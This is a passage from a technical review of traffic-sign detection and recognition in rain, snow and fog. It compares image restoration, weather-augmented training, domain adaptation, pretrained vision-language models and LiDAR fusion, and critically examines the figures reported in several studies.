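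Restored images that look good to people can help one detector and harm another. Eleven human raters liked the results of CGAN, a deraining network, best on images with rain streaks and second best on images with rain and mist. Its output raised Faster R-CNN's score on the car images from 16.5 to 23.4, the largest gain in the test, but gave YOLOv3 its lowest score on both image sets.

The test may have been unfair to the deraining networks. Li and colleagues describe the rain in the car images as mostly drops on the lens, and the rain in the surveillance images as rain with mist. Yet they say they used networks trained on rain with mist for the car images, and networks trained on drops for the surveillance images. Unless this is a writing error, each network was tested on a kind of rain it had not been trained on.

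*FogDrive*, a newer test on simulated fog, shows more clearly that better image quality does not always improve detection. It compares the dark channel prior, which needs no training, with a version of the transformer DehazeFormer trained further on the same kind of fog. The transformer's PSNR was 10 to 13 dB higher, so its typical pixel error was about a third to just under a quarter as large. But a detector using its images was no more accurate overall than one using the dark channel prior's images.

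### Training a restorer to help the detector

If a good likeness is the wrong goal, an engineer can train the restorer towards correct detection instead. The detector processes each restored image during training, and its error helps to adjust the restorer's weights. For a restorer weight θ, the slope is

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂P) · (∂P/∂R) · (∂R/∂θ)

where L is the detector's loss, P its output and R the restored image. From right to left, the factors give the effect of the weight on the image, of the image on the detector's output, and of that output on the loss.

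Engineers can train the restorer alone, keeping the detector's weights fixed, or train both networks together. A fixed detector behaves as before on clear images, which matters if a carmaker has already tested it thoroughly. Joint training lets the detector adapt to the restorer's artefacts, but engineers then need to recheck its performance in clear weather. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) mentions ERUP-YOLO, in which engineers optimised the preprocessing together with the detector.

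*MWFormer* kept the detector fixed and trained the restorer for a few more steps with the detector's classification and box-position errors as part of the loss, and detection improved.

In joint training, the restorer learns whatever changes make the detector it is trained with respond, even if they misrepresent the scene. Training penalises changes that cause false detections in the training images, but the restorer could still cause false detections in unfamiliar weather.

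### DFR-TSD, a restorer for traffic signs

The main test on traffic signs is by Ahmed, Kamal and Hasan (2020), in *DFR-TSD*. They used the simulated rain, snow, haze, dirty lens and lens blur of the CURE-TSD videos. Their system processes each frame in four steps:

1. A classifier looks at a reduced copy of the frame and decides whether it is clear or shows one of the five conditions.
2. If the frame is not clear, a restoration network for that condition processes it. All five networks have the same design, called Enhance-Net.
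3. A detector called SegU-Net, which has trained only on clear images, marks the pixels that belong to signs.
4. Another network identifies each sign.

Enhance-Net first shrinks the frame to a quarter of its width and height and stores more values for each location. Nine blocks of filters then correct the result one after another, and the last part of the network enlarges it to full size.

Ahmed and colleagues trained each Enhance-Net on crops of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels that contained signs. Their loss has three parts:

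L = L_sign + λ₁·L_feature + λ₂·L_detector

The first part, L_sign, is the mean absolute difference between the restored sign and the same sign in the clear video, computed only over the sign. L_feature makes the same comparison on the output of an early stage of a pretrained network. That stage responds to edges and contours, so L_feature should keep the strokes of digits sharp.

L_detector measures how well SegU-Net marks the restored sign. If o is the number of sign pixels it marks correctly, f the number of other pixels it marks by mistake and m the number of sign pixels it misses, the main term is

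1 − o/(o + αf + βm)

where α and β add up to 1. For a sign of 100 pixels, with 60 marked correctly, 40 missed and 10 false, equal weights give a loss of 0.29. A further term penalises each wrongly marked pixel. SegU-Net's own weights stay fixed, so only Enhance-Net learns.

The best balance between the three parts depended on the condition. For snow, Ahmed and colleagues weighted the detector's loss ten times as heavily as the sign comparison, but for lens blur they weighted the two equally.

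### What did DFR-TSD gain, and over what?

Ahmed and colleagues report that DFR-TSD reached a precision of 91.13% and a recall of 70.71%, which are 7.58 and 35.90 percentage points higher than SegU-Net achieved without restoration or any training on bad weather. The table shows that baseline and the versions they tried. "Detector's loss" means that the restorer also learned from SegU-Net's errors.

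| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SegU-Net trained on clear images | 83.55% | 34.81% |
| SegU-Net trained on clear and bad-weather images | 80.84% | 39.29% |
| Restoration, compared over the whole image | 93.19% | 60.69% |
| Restoration, compared over signs only | 92.98% | 64.70% |
| Whole image, plus detector's loss | 93.01% | 66.49% |
| Signs only, plus detector's loss | 91.76% | 68.71% |
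| Signs only, plus detector's loss and feature comparison | 91.68% | 69.89% |
| The same, with the best weights for each condition | 91.13% | 70.71% |

Against the retrained SegU-Net, the gains are 10.29 points in precision and 31.42 in recall.

Ordinary restoration of the whole image accounts for 26 points of the 36-point gain in recall over the baseline, which contradicts the claim by Ahmed and colleagues that it helps very little. Their special training added the other ten points but lowered precision by two. For every 100 signs, the system with this training found about ten more and made two or three more false reports.

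The two headline figures are averages over 25 test settings, five conditions at five levels of severity each. The paper describes the averages as including clear images, but they match its detailed results only if clear images are left out. Those detailed results also show large differences between conditions:

| Condition | Recall, level 1 | Recall, level 3 | Recall, level 5 | Precision, level 5 |
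|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 77.4% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 87.8% |
| Snow | 81.3% | 72.7% | 44.7% | 89.8% |
| Dirty lens | 81.6% | 80.6% | 75.7% | 92.6% |
| Lens blur | 80.7% | 78.6% | 73.8% | 92.6% |
| Haze | 59.0% | 57.8% | 50.7% | 87.3% |

On clear images, recall was 80.2% and precision 94.6%. The system therefore found signs behind light or moderate dirt slightly more often than in clear images, which suggests that Enhance-Net learned to make signs stand out to SegU-Net as well as to remove dirt. In the heaviest snow, the system still missed more than half of the signs. Ahmed and colleagues point out that some of these signs had lost almost all their shape and colour.

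They blame the low scores in haze on a shortage of training images, because the dataset has haze only in its real footage and not in the virtual town. But the real footage may be harder than the virtual footage even without haze. Recall was only 59% in the lightest haze, which is meant to have no visible effect, and eight points lower in the heaviest.

### How far can the DFR-TSD result be trusted?

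The comparison with retraining was unfair because restoration used five specialised networks and a classifier to choose between them, while a single retrained SegU-Net was used for every condition. A fairer test would use five retrained detectors and the same classifier.

Retraining SegU-Net also helped suspiciously little. Bad weather lowered its recall by 45 points, and retraining recovered less than five of them. In Pei and colleagues' study, retraining recovered 60% of the loss, and in *FogDrive* a detector trained on fog matched one working in clear weather. The way SegU-Net was built or retrained may have limited the improvement.

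Ahmed and colleagues also trained two general-purpose detectors, Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, on clear and bad-weather images. The detectors' recall was 46% and 44% respectively, and both had precision below 60%. Both were already worse than SegU-Net at finding signs in clear images, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether restoration helps.

The same software added weather effects to the training and test images, at the same five levels, so Enhance-Net could learn to undo those particular effects. It also needs a clear version of every training image, which does not exist for images taken from a moving vehicle in real rain. Retraining a detector on images of real rain only requires people to label the signs.

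Ahmed and colleagues state that the training videos gave them 29,400 frames for each level of a condition. At 300 frames per video, their 58 training videos would contain only 17,400. All 98 videos, including the 30 for testing, contain 29,400, so the researchers probably quoted the size of the whole dataset by mistake. If the networks did train on the test videos, the scores are far too high.

The paper counts a misread sign as a false report but not as a missed sign, so misreadings lower precision but not recall. If every false report were a misread sign, the share of signs read correctly would be about 66% instead of 71%. Because the paper does not separate misread signs from reports of signs that weren't there, its results can't show whether restoration ever invented a digit, such as by changing a 50 into an 80.

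*Traffic Sign Detection Under Adverse Environmental Conditions Based on CNN* (Gao, Hu and Liu, 2024) describes a similar but faster system. The system covers the same five conditions in the same videos. It uses a classifier, a separate Enhance-Net for each condition and the quicker YOLOv4 detector, with an emphasis on the sign regions. The paper reports 95.03% accuracy at 12.79 frames a second.

Gao, Hu and Liu's system processed 12.03 more frames a second than what they call the current benchmark, which must therefore have processed only 0.76 frames a second. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 39 m while the benchmark processes one frame, and just over 2 m while the new system does. The new system's accuracy was 2.81% below the benchmark's, which they attribute to training on only part of the dataset.

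The 95% accuracy is not comparable with DFR-TSD's 91% precision or 71% recall. Accuracy is an awkward measure for detection because almost all of an image contains no sign, so a program can be right about most of it without finding anything. The figure also doesn't measure how much restoration contributed, which would require a comparison with a detector run on the same images without Enhance-Net.

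### Switching restoration on and off

Restoration can spoil clear images, and most driving is in clear weather. Suppose restoration raises recall from 35% to 70% in bad weather but lowers it from 80% to 76% in clear weather, and that bad weather makes up 5% of driving. Average recall would be 77.8% without restoration and 75.7% with restoration always on. A switch that restored only the bad-weather frames would raise it to 79.5%, and one that also restored a tenth of the clear frames by mistake would still give 79.1%.

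DFR-TSD uses a classifier to select which frames to restore. The classifier labelled 99.98% of the test frames correctly and never sent a clear frame for restoration, so performance on clear images was unchanged. Its few errors were labelling frames with the lightest snow or dirt as clear, and those frames probably needed little restoration.

Real weather is probably harder to classify. The classifier had to recognise five artificial effects it had seen in training, and each frame had only one of them. Heavy rain on a real road often brings mist, spray and a wet lens. A switch that allows one label per frame would repair only part of the damage.

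Near the boundary between light fog and clear air, the classifier may also label one frame foggy and the next clear. The sign's appearance then changes abruptly, and the tracker gets inconsistent readings. A vehicle could avoid this by changing the restoration only after several frames get the same label.

Some systems choose how strongly to restore an image as well as whether to restore it. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) describes a small network that sorts images into light, medium and heavy fog and sends each to a dehazer of matching complexity. The paper claims 20% less computing time and gains of up to 13 points of mAP on real foggy images, though the typical gain is hard to judge from this maximum.

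The switch should also account for how the detector was trained. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for small drones on clear, foggy and restored images at five fog densities in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. Restoration helped most when the detector had trained only on clear images, but training with fog improved detection more consistently than restoration did. Small drones against an open sky resemble distant signs in size but not in background, so the size of these improvements may differ on a road.

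### Recent tests on real haze

*Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports results for the same detector, YOLOv10, on simulated and real haze. On simulated haze, restoring the image first raised mAP from 50.5 to between 77.9 and 79.9, depending on the restorer. On RTTS, a collection of real hazy street photographs, it raised mAP from 42.6 to between 45.5 and 46.1. The gain of about 3 points on real haze is still useful, but it is much smaller than the gain of almost 30 on simulated haze.

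*From Fog to Failure* (2025) found a similar gap. Adding a dehazing module improved detection on street scenes with simulated fog, but on the real hazy photographs in RTTS, a plain YOLOv5 detector scored 0.67 and beat every version of YOLOv5 that had a dehazing module.

Other restorers do better, at least according to their designers. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) reports that its restorer improved the accuracy of a fixed RetinaNet detector on RTTS and on the rainy surveillance images from the 2019 test. All five older deraining networks lowered RetinaNet's score on those surveillance images, so restorers may have improved since then, though independent tests would make the evidence more convincing.

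These studies compare restored images with untreated ones, using detectors that mostly haven't been trained on real bad weather. An engineer with a limited budget needs to know whether retraining on the same real images would help more. Gupta and colleagues came closer to answering this in 2024 by comparing restoration with training on real and on simulated bad weather. According to Pouladi and colleagues, Gupta's team found training generally more effective. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* describes the finding more cautiously, as showing that restored images did not necessarily give the best detection.

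Retraining and restoration can also work together. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of dehazing for aerial images, tested detectors trained on clear images and detectors trained on dehazed ones. The choice of dehazer noticeably affected the accuracy of the detectors trained on clear images. It mattered much less for those trained on dehazed images, because they had already adapted to the dehazer's changes in contrast, texture and colour.

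### Judging a restored sign by its meaning

Galshetwar and colleagues want researchers to test whether software extracts the correct rule from a restored sign. They argue that a sign's meaning depends on thin strokes and exact character shapes, which have to remain clear despite small size, slanted views and surface reflections. An error in restoring one stroke can carry over into the software's interpretation of the sign, and then into a driving decision. Their survey offers no experiment to support this, but the argument is consistent with the weaknesses of PSNR and SSIM, and detection scores have a similar weakness.

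Consider 100 foggy signs that all show a limit of 80:

| | Read correctly | Not read | Read as another limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without restoration | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| With restoration | 80 | 10 | 10 |

In this invented example, restoration raises recall from 60% to 80%. It also produces five times as many wrong speed-limit readings, and the restored image may be perfectly clear in each case. A vehicle that slows down or consults its map when it can't read a sign could well be safer without restoration.

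A useful test would record all three outcomes for the same signs before and after restoration, and list which speed limits the system confused. It would also record the recogniser's confidence in each wrong reading, because the vehicle may be able to reject a reading with low confidence.

Galshetwar and colleagues see promise in combining restoration and recognition in one system, and also in recognisers that work directly on degraded images. The second approach avoids the time that restoration takes and the risk that it will produce a false digit, but the recogniser must learn to handle the effects of bad weather without restoration.

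## Does training on bad weather work better?

Training a recogniser on bad-weather images usually improves its accuracy more than restoring each image first, as Pei and colleagues found for haze. Real bad-weather images are scarce and slow to label, so engineers also simulate bad weather, use unlabelled images, or start from a network already trained on a huge and varied collection.

### Why training sets contain so few foggy signs

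Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*, note that signs in training images are usually clearly visible, whereas weather and other factors can blur signs on real roads. General driving datasets also show mostly clear conditions. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, found that only 1,346 of the 10,000 BDD100K street images with pixel-by-pixel labels showed fog, night, rain or snow. Only 23 showed fog. If a sign dataset had the same share of foggy images, a sign type with 400 images would have about one in fog.

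Labelling is also harder in bad weather, which can make the digits on a sign unreadable. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore drove routes in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove them again in clear daylight and matched the pictures by GPS. When annotators couldn't recognise part of a bad-weather picture, they could consult the clear one. The resulting dataset, ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), has 4,006 images, which took an average of 3.3 hours each to label.

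ACDC gives every traffic sign the same label, so it can test whether a network marks the right pixels as "sign", but not whether the network can tell a 50 speed-limit sign from an 80 one. The scores below are intersection over union, calculated here on pixels instead of boxes.

### Adding simulated weather

Augmentation with simulated weather needs only labelled images taken in clear weather and a program that adds the weather. For an image cropped to a sign, the program can apply the fog formula with one transmission value and one airlight value for the whole image.

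After applying the fog formula, the simulation should add camera noise. At a transmission of 0.22, the formula reduces the difference between a sign's face and its digits from 150 levels to 34, but it also reduces the image's noise from 2 levels to about 0.4. The ratio of contrast to noise stays at 75, whereas a real camera in that fog would record about 17. Without the extra noise, the network trains on foggy images that are much less noisy than real ones.

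Simulated fog that is too dense can teach a network to guess. Suppose the fog hides the digits completely and the training set has four 50 signs for every 80 sign. The network minimises its loss by giving "50" a score of 0.8 for any blank disc with a red ring. On the road, it would then report a limit of 50 with some confidence even when the digits were hidden. Engineers can avoid this by limiting the density of the fog or by labelling training images with hidden digits "unreadable".

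Even carefully simulated fog may not prepare a network for real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues took the network from their 2017 study, which was trained on street scenes with simulated fog, and tested it on ACDC's real fog. It scored 45.6%, slightly below the 46.4% of a network trained on the clear scenes. A method that also used unlabelled pictures of real fog reached 51.2%, and a network trained on 400 labelled pictures of real fog reached 63.6%. The last network also had the advantage of training images from the same camera and country as the test images.

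### Training against the hardest weather

Ordinary augmentation alters training images at random, so many of the copies are too easy to teach the network much. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes an alternative called model-based robust training, which searches for the variations that are hardest for the recogniser.

A second network, the generator, first learns how a condition such as snow changes an image. It takes a clear image x and a setting δ, which controls the look of the snow, and produces a snowy image G(x, δ). The recogniser's weights w then have to minimise the average, over all training images, of

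max over δ of L(w; G(x, δ), y)

where y is the correct label and L the loss. In practice, a program can generate several versions of each image and train on the one with the largest loss. If the recogniser gives the correct label scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three snowy versions of a sign, the losses are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, and it trains on the third.

The method needs labelled images of clear signs and a collection of snowy images, which don't need labels. With some generators, the snowy images don't have to show the same signs. Robey also tries generators on image collections they weren't trained on. If that works for snow, a generator trained on ordinary street photographs could add snow to pictures of signs.

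Searching for the largest loss also finds the generator's mistakes. If a flake covers the digits in one version, or a 5 now looks like a 6, that version will probably have the largest loss, so the program will select it and train the recogniser towards a wrong answer. A snow generator doesn't prepare the recogniser for fog, either.

Robey's tests include CURE-TSR, the dataset of cropped signs with simulated conditions. All the snow in that dataset comes from one visual-effects program, so a generator can learn the look of that program's flakes. Success on heavier levels of the same snow would be useful evidence that training on light snow carries over to heavy snow, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to wet snow on a real lens.

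### Learning from unlabelled pictures

Vehicles can collect bad-weather pictures cheaply if nobody has to label them. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled clear images with unlabelled bad-weather ones, and researchers do this in several ways:

- Changing the style of the clear images. FDA, one of the methods tested on ACDC, swaps the broadest brightness patterns of a clear image for those of a bad-weather image. The edges and the label stay the same.
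- Self-training. The network labels the new images itself, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains on them. If it confidently reads foggy 80 signs as 50, it will learn that error more thoroughly.
- Aligning features. The loss includes a penalty for the distance between the network's average internal values on the two sets of images. This can go wrong if the sets contain different signs, for example if most of the foggy pictures come from motorways.

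Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight such methods with the same kind of network, using labelled clear images from the Cityscapes collection and unlabelled images from all four ACDC conditions. The table shows some of the methods' scores on traffic signs and on all 19 classes of object.

| Training | Signs | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 27.7% | 38.0% |
| Adaptation, AdaptSegNet | 9.7% | 33.4% |
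| Adaptation, CLAN | 40.7% | 39.0% |
| Adaptation, FDA | 44.9% | 45.7% |
| Adaptation, MRNet | 45.4% | 36.1% |
| 100 labelled bad-weather images | 42.6% | 47.1% |
| 1,600 labelled bad-weather images | 49.5% | 55.3% |

Six of the eight methods scored worse overall than the network trained only on clear images, but five improved on it for signs. On signs, the best method, MRNet, closed about 80% of the gap between that network and one trained with full labelling, and slightly beat training on 100 labelled images.

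That is encouraging, but three methods made the sign score worse, and AdaptSegNet lowered it by almost two thirds. An engineer needs labelled bad-weather images to test which method has worked. With a hundred such images, training on them directly is a serious alternative.

Matching bad-weather pictures with clear ones of the same place gives some of the benefit of full labels. A method called MGCDA, which uses such pairs from ACDC, raised the sign score of a stronger network from 47.5% to 53.3%. The same network reached 66.0% with full labels. A fleet of vehicles could probably go further with signs, because one vehicle's reading of a sign on a sunny day could serve as the label for another vehicle's picture of the same sign in fog.

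### Does training in one kind of weather help in another?

No training set will cover every kind of weather. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on each ACDC condition and tested it on all four. These scores cover all classes of object, not only signs:

| Trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 45.7% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% |
| Fog | 68.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.7% |
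| Rain | 65.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 46.0% |
| Snow | 59.2% | 69.3% | 70.5% | 38.0% |
| Night | 58.5% | 55.6% | 49.6% | 59.2% |

Networks trained on any bad condition did better in every other condition than the network trained on clear weather. The network trained only on fog scored 17 points more in snow than the one trained only on clear weather. Some of that gain must come from the camera and the Swiss roads, which are common to all the ACDC images but not to the clear training images. Night was the hardest condition, since no network trained on daytime images scored above 46% in the dark.

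Each network still did best, or very nearly best, in the weather it had trained on. A single network trained on all four conditions generally did even better, but it also had four times as many training images.

When each of the four networks was tested in the conditions it was trained for, they scored 72% on signs in fog, 76% in rain, 75% in snow and 54% at night. With suitable training, signs were much harder to find in darkness than in bad weather during the day.

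### Large pretrained models and TS-1M

A network may also cope better with poor images if it has already learned from a very large image collection. Vision-language models such as CLIP train on captioned images, and a carmaker can then train them a little further on signs, which is called fine-tuning. This still requires labelled signs, but the model doesn't have to learn everything about appearance from them.

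The broadest comparison for traffic signs is TS-1M, which Zhao and colleagues assembled from published sign collections and other public sources around the world. It has 1,267,558 images of 454 types of sign, with 1,033,947 for training and the rest for testing. They made roughly 290,000 of the images by altering others. They changed the position, size or angle in 40% of these copies, changed the brightness, contrast or colour in another 40%, and added blur or noise to the other 20%. None of the listed alterations simulates rain, snow or fog.

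Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models on these images. Ten were convolutional networks, transformers or mixtures of the two, pretrained on labelled photographs. Five had been pretrained on unlabelled photographs, and four were vision-language models. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 19 on the whole test set and on crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels.

| Model | All test images | Small crops | Loss in points |
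|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision-language | 95.33% | 93.13% | 2.2 |
| BLIP, vision-language | 94.48% | 91.75% | 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional | 94.28% | 90.88% | 3.4 |
| LLaVA, vision-language | 94.06% | 89.26% | 4.8 |
| ResNet50, convolutional | 92.60% | 87.68% | 4.9 |
| MAE, pretrained without labels | 91.60% | 83.32% | 8.3 |

CLIP was the most accurate on both sets and lost the least accuracy of these six models. The choice of model matters, since MAE's error rate doubled on small crops while CLIP's rose by about half. But vision-language training doesn't guarantee a small loss, as LLaVA lost about as much as ResNet50. Zhao and colleagues caution that the models differ in design and pretraining data, so CLIP's lead may not come from linking images and text.

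The label "low-clarity" refers to the small number of pixels in a crop, not to rain or fog. With the camera from the earlier examples, a sharp picture of a sign 100 m away in sunshine would count as low-clarity, but a picture of a sign 40 m away in dense fog would not. TS-1M contains pictures taken in rain and fog, but the published tests don't score them separately.

CLIP's other results suggest that it performs well on unfamiliar images. It scored 92.9% on types of sign with fewer than 40 test images, which also had few training images, while ResNet50 scored 83.8%. In ten further tests, Zhao and colleagues left a whole dataset out of the training, and usually its region too. CLIP averaged 93.5% on the omitted data and ResNet50 89.0%. These results may well not carry over to unfamiliar weather, because a foreign sign seen in clear air has lost none of its detail.

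Pretraining alone was not enough for vision-language models to recognize the signs reliably. Before fine-tuning, CLIP classified 6.6% of the signs correctly, BLIP 14.3% and LLaVA 10.6%. Describing each sign's usual setting and rule in the text prompt helped a little, but no model reached 18%.

Gan and colleagues got much better results without any training on signs, with accuracies of 85% to 97% on five sets of images from Germany, Belgium, China and Japan. They used large multimodal models, which accept pictures and text together, and prompted them in several steps. The model first describes the road scene and narrows the answer to a list of candidates. It then compares the sign with written descriptions of the standard designs and of the differences between similar signs. The two studies used different models and sets of signs, so prompting may explain only part of the difference in results.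 These scores do not separate good weather from bad.

Prompts can also reduce accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with plain sign names and then added descriptions of the setting and the rule during testing, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.4%. An engineer who wanted to mention fog in the prompt would probably have to train the model with such prompts too.

Some of these models are too slow for a vehicle. On a powerful desktop graphics card, CLIP classified 294 images a second, compared with 434 for ResNet50, but LLaVA classified only eight and BLIP-2 four.

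The field test in the same study demonstrated mapping. A test vehicle drove about 1.4 km of university roads, and the system placed 34 signs on a map with their names and rules.

### HACTNet and the real bad-weather images

Tests of sign classification in real fog, rain and snow are rare, so one with high scores deserves a close look. Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion for Real-Time Traffic Sign Recognition in Adverse Environments*, present HACTNet, a small classifier that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. At each location in the image, it mixes their outputs as

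F = α·F_conv + (1 − α)·F_trans

where the network calculates the weight α from both outputs. Where fog or darkness has spoiled the fine detail, α can fall and give the transformer's view of the whole sign more influence.

HACTNet trained on German signs with altered copies, but not with simulated weather. The alterations included rotation, changes in brightness and contrast, noise, and patches that hid part of the sign. Without the hidden patches, accuracy in one set of tests fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. Devgan and colleagues then tested HACTNet and two standard networks on signs from ACDC, with no further training:

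| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 86.3% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 90.1% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| HACTNet | 93.8% | 85.4% | 94.2% | 92.7% |

If these figures are right, ordinary augmentation already solves much of the problem in daytime weather, provided that another system has located the sign. The paper also reports dangerous errors by the other two networks. ResNet-50 misclassified a stop sign in deep snow as a 70 km/h limit, and the transformer misclassified a no-entry sign in heavy rain as a 50 km/h limit.

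However, it is hard to tell what the test measured. Devgan and colleagues say they used ACDC's "classification subset", but the dataset that Sakaridis and colleagues describe has no such subset and no labels for types of sign. Someone must have cropped the signs and labelled them by type. Devgan and colleagues don't say who did this or how, or how many signs there were.

These details could change the result a lot. Two signs on one post may form a single region in ACDC's labels, so a program could crop them together. HACTNet recognizes only 43 German sign types, so any other Swiss sign had to be left out. If the person naming the signs also skipped those they couldn't read, the test excluded the hardest cases. The number of signs matters too. With 200 foggy signs, HACTNet's lead over the transformer in fog would be about seven signs.

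Other figures in the paper are inconsistent, which raises doubts about its record-keeping. It gives HACTNet's accuracy on Chinese signs as 87.5% in one place and 69.5% in another, both without adaptation. It also gives HACTNet 7.9 million weights in the main results but 2.0 million in the tests of its parts. The ACDC test is weak evidence about real weather until someone repeats it with a published list of signs.

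### What does it cost in clear weather?

Training on bad weather does not have to lower accuracy in clear weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained one network on both the clear Cityscapes images and the ACDC images. It scored 81.2% on Cityscapes, compared with 80.4% for the same design trained on Cityscapes alone. On ACDC it scored 74.8%, almost the same as a network trained only on ACDC, which scored 75.0%. They suggest that the added variety keeps a large network from fitting the clear images too closely.

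Training a finished recogniser further on new images alone can make it less accurate on the kind it learned first. Devgan and colleagues report that further training on Belgian signs cut HACTNet's accuracy on German signs from 97.4% to 85.3%. With a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for German signs, accuracy fell only to 94.1%. Further training on snowy images alone could plausibly reduce clear-weather accuracy in a similar way, and the simplest protection is to mix clear images into every round of training.

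Training against the worst case is more likely to reduce accuracy in clear weather. In a separate experiment on small photographs of objects, Robey trained networks to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels. Putting more emphasis on resistance made the networks less accurate on unaltered photographs. Natural weather is a different kind of change, so the size of the effect may differ. Even a small loss in clear weather matters because, if bad weather again makes up 5% of driving, each point of recall lost in clear weather cancels 19 points gained in bad weather.

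The effect on false alarms is less well known. The TS-1M and HACTNet tests can't measure it, because every image in them contains a sign. The risk lies with detectors, because one trained on signs almost hidden by fog learns to report a sign on very little evidence and may then report pale discs that aren't signs.

Ahmed and colleagues' retrained detector fits that pattern. For every 100 signs in simulated bad weather, it found four or five more than the detector trained on clear images, but it also made two or three more false reports. However, Seraj and colleagues trained a detector only on fair-weather images, and more than half of its reports in cloud and snow were wrong. Bad-weather training could remove many such false alarms, particularly if it includes snowy scenes without signs. To settle the question, researchers could set the confidence thresholds of two detectors so that both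 make the same number of false reports in clear weather, then compare their recall and false reports in fog, rain and snow.

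## How well are signs found in bad weather on real roads?

In a Qualcomm road test that Lazar and colleagues published in August 2026, the system missed slightly more signs in fog than in clear weather, but fewer in rain and snow. Qualcomm's vehicles had recorded more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries with cameras and LiDAR, whereas Seraj and colleagues' track test used 28 signs. The overall miss ratio of 0.49% suggests that bad weather hardly affects whether the system finds a sign, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the system can read it. The system also probably processed recordings instead of running live in a vehicle.

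### How LiDAR picks out a sign

A sign's sheeting sends much of a LiDAR pulse straight back to the laser, so the sign stands out from the trees and walls around it. White high-intensity sheeting with an R_A of 250 returns about 800 times as much visible light as a matt white surface, and the difference is probably also large in the infrared that most LiDARs use.

Lazar and colleagues first tried to locate signs directly from the LiDAR's 3D points. Beyond 100 m, only a few pulses hit each sign, even after the program combined several sweeps of the laser. This detector's AP fell from 0.68 for signs within 50 m to 0.20 for signs 150 to 200 m away. It also needed almost perfect alignment between the sensors. An error of 0.1° moves a point by 35 cm at 200 m, half the width of a 0.7 m sign.

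They then made the camera image the main input and used LiDAR to support it:

1. The program combines points from several sweeps, correcting for the vehicle's motion between them.
2. It projects the points onto the camera image to make a map of distance and a map of reflected strength. In the strength map it keeps the strongest return in each small area, so that a single hit on a sign isn't averaged away.
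3. A fusion network shifts the places where it samples the image towards strongly reflecting spots, which corrects small misalignments.
4. The network gives more weight to places that are both flat and reflective. This helps it ignore other shiny objects, such as metal barriers.
5. A detector draws boxes around the signs, using the combined data.

The table compares this system with the same detector using only the camera.

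| Measure | Camera only | Camera and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| AP, all signs | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| AP, lenient overlap of 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| AP, small signs | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| AP, medium signs | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AP, large signs | 0.89 | 0.90 |

LiDAR helped most with small signs, which are usually the distant ones, but most of the detection performance came from the camera. Lazar and colleagues don't split this comparison by weather, so it doesn't show whether LiDAR is more useful in rain or fog than in clear air.

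Lidar may help somewhat in fog. When the optical range is 200 m, fog removes about 95% of a pulse's light on the way to a sign 100 m away and back. If the sign's sheeting works as well in infrared as in visible light, the sign would still return roughly 40 times as much light as a matt white surface at the same distance in clear air. However, fog droplets also reflect light back, which Lazar and colleagues name as a source of false points. Dew or frost on the sign would also weaken the signal.

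### Miss ratios by weather

Lazar and colleagues divided the recordings into 221,068 sequences averaging about 41 seconds each. The hours in the table are calculated as if all sequences were equally long.

| Weather | Sequences | Approximate hours | Miss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 176,238 | 1,990 | 0.52% |
| Light rain | 26,898 | 300 | 0.38% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 60 | 0.34% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 14 | 0.44% |
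| Light snow | 4,182 | 47 | 0.36% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 23 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 18 | 0.72% |
| Haze | 98 | 1 | 0.17% |

The system missed 72 of every 10,000 signs in fog, 52 in clear weather and 27 in heavy snow. The paper also lists thunderstorms, violent rain and hail, but these total only 39 sequences, too few to be informative.

The paper doesn't give the number of signs in each category. If each sequence had ten signs, the fog category would have about 16,300, and the system would have missed 117 of them, compared with 85 at the clear-weather rate. That difference is probably too large to be chance if the misses were independent, but one badly placed camera or one foggy road could have caused many of the misses. The haze category would have about 980 signs and one or two misses, compared with five at the clear-weather rate, which is too few for its low miss ratio to be more than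 very weak evidence.

The label "fog" also covers very different conditions. At 100 m, a sign keeps 72% of its contrast in fog with an optical range of 900 m, but only about 0.2% in fog with a range of 50 m. If most of the 18 hours were in thin fog, the average could look good even if dense fog hid nearly every distant sign.

### Does slower driving explain the surprise?

Lazar and colleagues credit slower driving for the low miss ratios in rain and snow. Between 100 m and 20 m from the sign, a camera taking 30 frames a second records about twice as many frames at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) as at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s):

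80 m ÷ 13.9 m/s × 30 frames/s ≈ 173 frames

80 m ÷ 27.8 m/s × 30 frames/s ≈ 86 frames

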